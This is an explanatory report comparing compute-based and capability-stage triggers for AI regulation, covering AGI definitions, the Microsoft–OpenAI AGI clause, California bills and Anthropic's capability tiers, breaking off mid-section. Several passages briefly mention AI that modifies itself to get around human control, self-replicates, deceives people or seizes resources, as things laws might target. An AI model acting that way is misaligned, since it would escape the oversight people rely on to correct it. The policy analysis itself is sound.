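# Capability Stages or Continuous Measures: What Should Trigger AI Regulation?

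## What is the difference between a stage trigger and a measure trigger?

Governments and companies have begun to write rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rules call for safety plans, outside testing, tighter security or reports of serious incidents. These duties would overwhelm the maker of a spam filter, so each rule needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its developer that makes a duty apply. A stage trigger depends on a named category of capability, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at almost all mental work) or a level in a company's own safety policy. A measure trigger depends on a value on a numerical scale, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or its score on a test. The threshold is the point where the duty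 begins, either a value on the scale or the edge of the category.

Triggers of this sort are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives examples from other fields. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision, online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the European Union (EU) face greater scrutiny, and children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. The aim is to match the regulatory burden to the risk.

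### Why danger needs a stand-in

A lead limit works because a laboratory can measure the substance that poisons children. Aviation regulators are nearly as well placed. They can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have the data and know how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, explains that this is hard to do for AI because there is little historical data, the systems may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how people and institutions use them.

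Lawmakers therefore pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the rule is meant to address. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, addresses "catastrophic risk", which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee puts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

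The main alternative is to look at what the model can do. Tests of this, called capability evaluations, can include dangerous tasks, such as finding exploitable holes in software or giving clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen. Companies use these tests to place their models in capability tiers, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Each company defines the tiers in its own safety framework, and each tier requires set safeguards.

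The term "frontier model", which most of these rules use for their target, is neither a stage trigger nor a measure trigger. It means a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) found no single agreed definition, and the proposed definitions differ in kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance on general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one with broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks, trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can therefore stop being frontier under the first definition just because its rivals improve, but not under California's,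 because the number of operations already used to train it can't decrease.

The available proxies lie along a chain from computation to capability, to use, to harm. Compute is the easiest to count and the furthest from the harm. The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability as a compromise, since it is closer to the hazard than compute and easier to measure than risk itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors compute because evaluations cannot account for failures nobody has thought of. That is a real weakness of testing, but a compute count does not identify those failures either. It only brings more models under scrutiny. Proxies closer to the harm also become available later. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but evaluation results require a finished model, and downstream impact can be measured only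 after deployment.

### What regulators observe, and how duties respond

Regulators observe a category under a stage trigger and a quantity under a measure trigger. That choice is separate from how the duty responds, so a number does not necessarily give a smooth rule, or a named stage an abrupt one. A stepped duty applies in full on one side of a threshold and not at all on the other. A graduated duty grows heavier as the measured quantity rises, as income tax grows with income.

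All four combinations exist, at least as proposals. The nearest example of a stage with graduated duties is the audit scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, which has a basic level of outside audit for frontier AI generally and a deeper one for the companies closest to the state of the art. SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, is an example of a number with graduated duties. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may spend on AI that improves itself.

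| | Stepped duty | Graduated duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage trigger** (a named category) | A company's capability tier: when a model reaches the tier, a set package of safeguards applies | The audit scheme of Brundage and colleagues: deeper audits for developers in the more advanced category |
| **Measure trigger** (a number) | SB 53: duties begin above 10^26 FLOP of training compute | SB 27: the computing power a company must keep away from self-improvement grows with its total |

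Neither example in the right-hand column is purely graduated. Adding stages brings a system closer to a graduated duty, but each stage still starts at a threshold. SB 27 would apply only to the five fastest-moving companies, so a company would also cross a threshold when it entered the scheme.

The bottom-left cell causes the most confusion. A rule set at 10^26 FLOP is stepped, though it looks continuous because training compute is a continuous quantity. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule, in which regulators compare a quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such a rule ignores everything about the number except which side of the fixed value it falls on.

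Take an invented model, Heron, with a training compute of 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 3 percent short of the California line. Give it a sibling at 1.03 × 10^26, 3 percent over. Suppose that the duty is 1,000 hours of outside testing (also invented; SB 53 contains nothing of the kind). Writing C for training compute and H for hours, the stepped version is

H = 0 if C ≤ 10^26, and H = 1,000 if C > 10^26.

Heron's developer owes nothing and the sibling's developer owes 1,000 hours. A graduated version on the same scale could start from zero at 10^24 FLOP and add 500 hours for every tenfold increase:

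H = 500 × log₁₀(C / 10^24), for C above 10^24.

Heron's developer now owes about 993 hours, and its sibling's developer owes about 1,006. Both versions use the same measure and the same two models, but the gap shrinks from 1,000 hours to 13. But developers far below the old line now owe hours too. A model at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the California figure, would need 500 hours.

### Rules and standards

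Much of the disagreement between supporters of stages and supporters of numbers repeats an older debate in law and economics about rules and standards. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, such as "drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour". A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets its content afterwards from whoever judges the case. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, since lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because people must predict how an adjudicator will see their conduct and the adjudicator must then decide. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out at little cost how it applies to what they are planning.

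Measure triggers tend to work like rules, and stage triggers like standards. A developer budgeting a training run can work out whether it will cross 10^26 and prepare. Brundage and colleagues, whose own definition is based on capability, accept that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. With a stage trigger, somebody has to decide whether a model has reached AGI, or whether its help to a would-be poisoner is serious enough for the next tier, and that decision usually comes after the model is finished. How courts read these terms may also surprise developers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the field's vocabulary, warns that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may not be what AI researchers had in mind.

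Measure triggers tend to settle more in advance than stage triggers do, but this is only a tendency. The EU's AI Act treats a model above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk by default, yet it also leaves a good deal to judgment. As Bommasani and colleagues describe it, the regulator may weigh other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel may raise an alert about a model below the threshold. A stage can also be largely defined in advance if whoever writes it names the tests and the pass marks. The length of a definition is a poor guide to how much it settles in advance, because, as Kaplow points out, how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate questions. A company could describe a tier over ten pages and still leave the decisive judgment until the test results come in.

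Rules are expected to take a lot of work to write, but compute thresholds don't fit that pattern well. A legislature can adopt "greater than 10^26" in a single clause because it has skipped the laborious part, which is finding out which models are dangerous. This saves work at first but later leads to errors in classifying models near the threshold.

### How a trigger can fail

A trigger can fail because developers game it, avoiding a duty by changing the measurement, the label or the definition while the danger stays the same. Heron's developer might deliberately stop training at 97 percent of the limit and make up the lost performance by letting the model compute for longer each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews the existing compute thresholds, found none that attaches a duty to computation used to answer questions. People can also exploit a rule's wording.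 The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Institute for Law & AI says the Soviet Union developed a system that could position such weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit. If a stage trigger lets the developer judge whether it applies, the easiest way to avoid the duty may be to do nothing. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that widespread "null compliance" can follow when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them.

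A threshold cliff is a large jump in duties between two nearly identical cases on either side of a threshold, such as Heron and its sibling, which are 1,000 hours apart. Cliffs occur because duties increase in steps, so stage triggers have them as well as numerical ones. Critics tend to blame them on numerical triggers, where they are easy to see. Two models that differ by a few test answers can fall into different capability tiers. The jump in duties is as large as it is for Heron, but without a public number, few outsiders will notice how close the models were.

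Action may come too late because the trigger is met only after the danger has arrived, or because the safeguards then take time to build. The second delay, called response lag, runs from when a model meets the trigger to when the required safeguards are in force. The Frontier Model Forum says protections against biological, chemical or serious cyber misuse may take significant resources and lead time, so it wants thresholds in place before development begins. A forecast of training compute gives the developer some of that time. An evaluation of a finished model gives less, and by then the company's own staff may be using the model, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a source of risk even if no outside customer ever uses it. A compute trigger can also be met late. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so an update of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would take Heron over the threshold, to 1.01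 × 10^26, perhaps months after its release, when millions of people are already using it.

Even if nobody games a trigger and the safeguards are ready on time, it can be set in the wrong place. A trigger is overinclusive when it covers harmless models and underinclusive when it misses dangerous ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, compute thresholds do both, because they miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. If testers found that Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen, SB 53 would still not apply to it. Stage triggers can miss dangerous models too. Brundage and colleagues admit that their definition of frontier AI, which is based on general ability, would leave out a specialised system that is dangerous in one field and mediocre at everything else.

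Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AB 1, another California bill of December 2026, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The law would then cover Heron, but also every harmless general-purpose model between the old threshold and the new one. Only a proxy that tracks danger more closely can reduce both errors at once. Missing a dangerous model is the worse error, because that model could cause the catastrophe the law exists to prevent, while a needless audit costs money and may deter a small company from launching a product. That is a reason to set the threshold low, and also to keep the duties just above it light.

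A threshold that is right when it is adopted can also become wrong within a few years. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined by a speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

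## Can "AGI" or "superintelligence" serve as a legal trigger?

If a law takes effect at AGI, someone has to decide whether a particular model is AGI. The checks they would have to make depend heavily on the law's definition of AGI.

### What a regulator would have to check

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that anyone signing a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition. A regulator would need one too, and would have to list the work people are paid for and decide how much each kind counts. Weighting jobs by hours worked instead of wages would make drivers and shop staff count for more relative to surgeons and lawyers, so a system that cannot lift anything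 might meet the definition when work is weighted by wages but not when it is weighted by hours.

The regulator would also need evidence that the system outperforms people at this work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares families of AGI definitions by how well a public body could rule on whether a system meets them. It concludes that the body could not reach a verdict under economic definitions without evidence of AI replacing labour. Most of that evidence appears after companies start using a system, which is late for a rule meant to prevent harm.

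In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called *Levels of AGI*, which classifies systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a critique that collects rival definitions, defines performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues put the general systems of the time on a lower level, "Emerging".

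Percentiles are less precise than they look because they depend on a list of tasks and a sample of skilled adults who have done them. Suppose Heron, the invented model from the previous section, beats the median professional at 60 tasks out of 100. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if "most" means nearly all. Whoever chose the tasks could also have changed the result by leaving out twenty that involve listening.

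Generality is harder still, because the grid has only two values for it, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this and would instead use five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Five levels are more informative, but a legislature would then have to choose a level on each axis. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the Levels paper, finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, which makes it harder for policymakers to write effective rules.

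Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, specify the test in much more detail. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities behind most major intelligence tests designed since the late 1990s: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the score, and the tasks resemble psychologists' tests for people, such as retelling a story after a delay.

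GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions. Different graders can also give the same system different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. That variation is tolerable in research, but if a legal duty began at 80 percent, a developer whose system scored 81 would appeal.

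### A percentage still needs a cut-off

Scoring AGI out of 100 turns it from a stage that a model has or hasn't reached into a continuous measure, so a legal trigger based on it needs a threshold like any other measure. Hendrycks and colleagues place AGI at 100 percent, which stands for mastery of everything tested and is more than a college degree implies. A legislature worried about powerful AI would probably pick a lower figure, such as 70 or 90, and the score gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

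It also needs a rule for combining the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90 percent while scoring zero on memory storage, and would then be seriously impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took their published scores and combined them in other ways, using a family of averages with one adjustable exponent, p:

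AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, so a high score can make up for a low one. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. Fourati proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

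| How the ten scores are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over the range | 7% | 24% |

A law with a 50 percent threshold would cover GPT-5 under the ordinary average but not under the other three. The 16 percent figure is especially sensitive to an arbitrary choice. It comes from multiplying the scores, so a single zero would make the result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one in a million. One in a trillion would also avoid a zero, but the same ten scores would then yield about 4 percent. If a statute left such details to a technical annex, whoever wrote the annex would make much of the decision about which systems the law covers.

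Even a well-built AGI score might not track how dangerous an AI is. Hendrycks and colleagues list other strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. For example, "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could run sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. An AI that forgets every conversation could still be able to do either, and a law triggered only by AGI would not cover it.

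Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the Levels grid, the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, and an approach that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other raters might disagree about particular cases. But better evidence about the models would not make the definitions give the same result, because they measure different things. Someone has to choose which definition to use, so the interests of whoever chooses matter.

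### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI made a binding contract depend on AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI was achieved. According to Aguilera Briones, public reporting indicates that OpenAI made the initial decision on whether it had been. OpenAI, which had written the best-known definition of AGI, would therefore also apply it, and it stood to gain from deciding that AGI had been achieved.

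A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly made the test more concrete. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies did not publish the agreement, but Willison traces the account to a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology news site, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The threshold protected Microsoft from an early declaration, but the parties could still dispute whether it had been met, because judging a system's ability to generate profits requires a forecast. The threshold also has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. That hardly mattered in a contract about money, but a regulator could not use the same test for safety, because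 a model able to design a pathogen might lose money.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by the company. The new terms also made less depend on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights still depended on AGI.

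Under the published terms, the panel checks OpenAI's judgment only after OpenAI declares AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but could not act if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. That suited the contract, because OpenAI had reason to declare early. Under a safety law, a declaration would bring duties, so a developer would prefer never to make one. A legislature that copied the panel would therefore guard well against premature declarations but not against the more likely abuse, a developer's failure to declare.

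The same agreement also contained a trigger based on a measurable quantity. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been achieved, its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. On 27 April, they announced terms that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and continued OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead. A date and a cap had replaced the contested category, and the date can be verified without a panel.

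The parties redesigned the AGI trigger twice within seven years, each time changing who could certify AGI or how much depended on it. These changes do not establish that AGI was unworkable as a trigger. Aguilera Briones cautions that the companies never gave their reasons, and that it is unclear from the published terms whether the panel keeps any role. The companies may have wanted a different commercial deal.

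A private contract is imperfect evidence about law in other ways too. The two companies could drop the clause whenever both wanted to, while a statute stays in force until a legislature finds the votes to amend it. Aguilera Briones adds that a state that adopts someone else's definition has no such say when its makers revise it. On the other hand, a legislature can give an agency powers to inspect and make rules, which no contracting party has, and courts can clarify vague terms case by case. OpenAI never announced AGI under the clause, so no panel or judge ever had to decide a case. Still, two companies with close access to the technology and strong reasons to avoid a lawsuit kept rewriting their trigger, so a legislature should not expect to get a similar one right the first time.

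### Banning an outcome, or what leads to it

Some campaigners want an international ban on AGI, which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, argues that such a ban would be useless. A rule that identifies AGI only by the final harm cannot apply until that harm has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

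This claim is too strong if taken literally. A law against AI that *could* cause extinction can apply beforehand, just as a law against dangerous driving applies before anyone crashes. The difficulty is proving the danger. A court can recognise dangerous driving because everyone has seen how crashes happen, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction, so each side would bring experts and the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove the danger would probably lose until it was too late, which is close to the essay's conclusion, though for a different reason.

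The essay's second argument is that companies would exploit a vague ban on AGI. Courts apply vague terms every day, such as when they decide whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but society can tolerate occasional errors in those cases. An AGI ban would probably fall under product-safety law, where the usual penalty is a fine. Companies would then follow the letter of the law while avoiding perhaps 80 percent of what it was meant to achieve, as multinationals do with tax.

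As a remedy, the essay proposes banning precursors, the particular capabilities that would make a catastrophe possible. Its model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. EU data-protection law similarly lets regulators fine a company for weak security even if nobody has broken in. For AI, the banned precursors might include a demonstrated ability to self-replicate, deceive people or seize resources.

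This is an improvement, since testers can look for self-replication in a laboratory but not for extinction. But the nuclear list works because physics leaves so few ways to build a bomb. Nobody has shown that an AI would need to copy itself to cause a catastrophe, so a list could miss other ways it could do so. The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, had this problem. It listed models and features such as folding stocks, and comparably powerful rifles without those features stayed on sale. Each precursor also needs its own threshold, because a model that bluffs in poker is deceiving people in some sense, and no legislature would want to ban it for that.

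Supporters of a ban have answered in several ways, and one replied to the essay with a draft that sets numerical limits. It would prohibit training any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or is expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The supporter concedes that these limits could prove too strict or too loose, and would err on the side of caution. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, so whatever the ban is called, it would stop development at roughly that level.

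Another reader, who works in Tokyo, defended vagueness. In this reader's experience, Japan's tax authority is far more willing than Western ones to penalise companies that go right up to the legal limit. It keeps the limit ambiguous, decides for itself when somebody has violated the spirit of the law, and publishes guidance that does not bind it if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI authority could work the same way. The reader admits that this invites corruption and instability, and relies on officials' professionalism to prevent them. This is the best answer to the tax-avoidance argument, because a company cannot stop just short of a limit it cannot identify, but it also leaves honest developers unsure where the limit is.

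Other supporters would start with a plainly overbroad definition and narrow it as researchers learn which systems are safe. They think waiting for the right wording is riskier, because developers keep working in the meantime. They also point out that campaigners can use a ban on superintelligence as a slogan and leave the drafting of the statute to lawyers, much as "assault weapons" was shorthand for a long list. The essay accepts part of this, calling talk of an AGI ban useful rhetoric that keeps extinction on the agenda. The remaining disagreement is about what the text of the law would say.

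### Superintelligence and self-improvement in bills

Legislators have started to write these terms into legislation, but the legal scholarship is discouraging. *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, argues that even "artificial intelligence" fails the most important requirements for a legal definition. It recommends that policymakers start from the risks they want to reduce and name the causes, such as a technical approach, an application like facial recognition, or a capability. "Superintelligence" is unlikely to meet the requirements for a legal definition any better, since it refers to AI beyond the human level, which nobody has yet observed.

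US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Andrew Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. As introduced in 2025, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. A system that somebody could easily modify to have all these traits also counts.

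The bill's definition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for an AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A system that only equals people could be a superintelligence under the bill but AGI in their scheme. The words "may" and "plausibly" let officials act on a possibility, which leaves them less to prove but gives a developer's lawyers plenty to contest.

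That looseness matters less because the definition does not trigger duties. The bill's testing duty applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Superintelligence comes in later, when officials must draw up options for preventing or managing it if it seems likely to arise. Courts might therefore never need to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent.

California's AB 1, a bill from December 2026, has a similar structure. Mowshowitz reports that it would add recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) to the catastrophic risks in the state's existing law, while a compute threshold would determine which models are covered. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well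 as before release. Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would also have state-assigned evaluators working inside them. The definition of self-improvement would therefore affect only what developers must look for when they assess their models.

A statute that refers to recursive self-improvement has to distinguish it from routine AI development, a problem Krystal Jackson takes up in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology. Engineers already use AI to write code and prepare training data, so AI has been improving AI for some time. Hendrycks and colleagues set a demanding standard, defining "Recursive AI" as AI that can independently conduct the entire research and development cycle, producing markedly more advanced systems without human input. If a legislature copied that wording,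 a company could avoid the definition by having one employee approve each training run. If the legislature deleted "entire" and "without human input", the definition would cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to speed up a script. A definition between these extremes would have to set a number for how much of the research AI does.

In a law built like AB 1, a poor definition is tolerable. If it is too broad, a risk assessment includes some unnecessary pages, and if it is too narrow, the on-site evaluators may still notice what is happening. A poor definition would be a more serious problem in a ban, where the named stage would itself be the trigger. Mowshowitz mentions a companion bill, SB 11, that would impose an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the package as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI. Under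 such a law, a laboratory that falls within the definition would have to stop while one just outside it could continue, so companies would dispute every word of the definition.

### Why lawmakers might name a stage anyway

Legislators keep returning to named stages despite these difficulties, and one good reason is that the names describe what people are afraid of. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy for self-improving AI "the worst idea in the history of humanity". A voter can understand a law against machines that redesign themselves, and can complain when a company builds one and the law does not apply. With a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations, the public has to trust that experts chose a figure that corresponds to its fears, and cannot easily tell when the figure no longer does.

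A named stage also doesn't tie the law to one technique. Morris and colleagues deliberately defined their levels by what a system can do, not how it works. If developers reached the same abilities with a hundredth of the training compute, a law based on abilities would still apply, while a law based on a compute threshold would need amending. This flexibility justifies some vagueness in a statute that has to last decades, because methods in the field change within a year or two.

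A named stage has this advantage only if somebody can declare that a model has reached it. Aguilera Briones suggests asking of any AGI definition who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. In the early Microsoft–OpenAI arrangement, OpenAI filled the first two roles. A legislature that wants to use a named stage can do better by making a public body responsible for certification and giving it access to unreleased models and the power to open a case without waiting for an announcement from the developer.

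## What happened when companies tied safeguards to capability tiers?

AI companies have used capability tiers as their own stage triggers since 2023. Each company writes its tiers, decides when a model has reached one and revises them when it sees fit, so one party fills all three roles that Aguilera Briones lists. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the first to publish a policy with such tiers, so it has the longest record of using one.

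### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a company's promise to apply certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain ability. The company names a dangerous ability, such as guiding someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing the model, and others stop thieves from copying its weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run it. The company tests new models for the ability during development. If a model has it, the company must put the safeguards in place before release, and under the strictest policies it must stop development until they are ready.

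The tests only work if testers try hard to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by letting it reason at length or make many attempts. Otherwise the model will look safer than it is. Testers also need a safety margin, because the next model may be far more capable than the last one tested. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold margin in scale, so that testers would have warning well before a model became dangerous.

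Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, tests it for help with biological weapons. If Heron gets basic laboratory questions wrong, it is below the threshold. If novices using it succeed at the hardest steps in a real laboratory, it is above. But Heron might answer every written question correctly before anyone has run the laboratory trial. The burden of proof would then decide which safeguards apply, even with the same tier and test results. A policy that requires proof of danger would allow Heron's release with ordinary safeguards, while a policy that requires the company to rule out the danger would apply the stricter set.

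Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all tied safeguards to capability tiers. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. OpenAI's labels instead describe a model's capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. A model counts as High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels separately for each type of risk. In its framework of September 2025, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on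 a severe scale.

"Meaningful" and "severe" are open to interpretation by whoever applies them. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research uses numbers, but it still depends on an estimate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the February 2026 wording, which describes a model able to "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". That speed-up can't be measured directly, because the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without the model's help.

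### Anthropic's tiers from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. The policy defined safety levels ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. Anthropic planned to define those once it knew more about what stronger models could do. It also committed to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next capability level before it had adequate safeguards.

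Looking back on its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the tiers were meant to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that staff would build them in time. The company also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that a crossed threshold would give governments a clear moment to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have followed Anthropic.

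The commitment to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version set a much lower bar. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote now allowed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This could happen in any month because several companies are close in capability.

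Anthropic also keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which includes its own breaches in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the company had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk from these breaches to be minimal, and the public knows about them only because the company disclosed them. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months and conceded that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence. A regulator would not normally let a company that missed a deadline set itself a longer one, though the longer interval may have been sensible.

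In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically increase the rate at which models improve. The same revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Both changes increased the number of boundaries that people could dispute.

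The tiers had their main success two months later, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model was past the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it was. The safeguards were ready because work on them had begun well before. In October 2024 the company had described plans for four layers of protection: vetting for customers who needed looser restrictions, classifiers (smaller AI models that screen questions and answers), slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for fixing newly found ways around the other layers. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. This is the company's own account of its motives, but the timing is consistent with it, and other companies later introduced similar classifiers for biological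 weapons.

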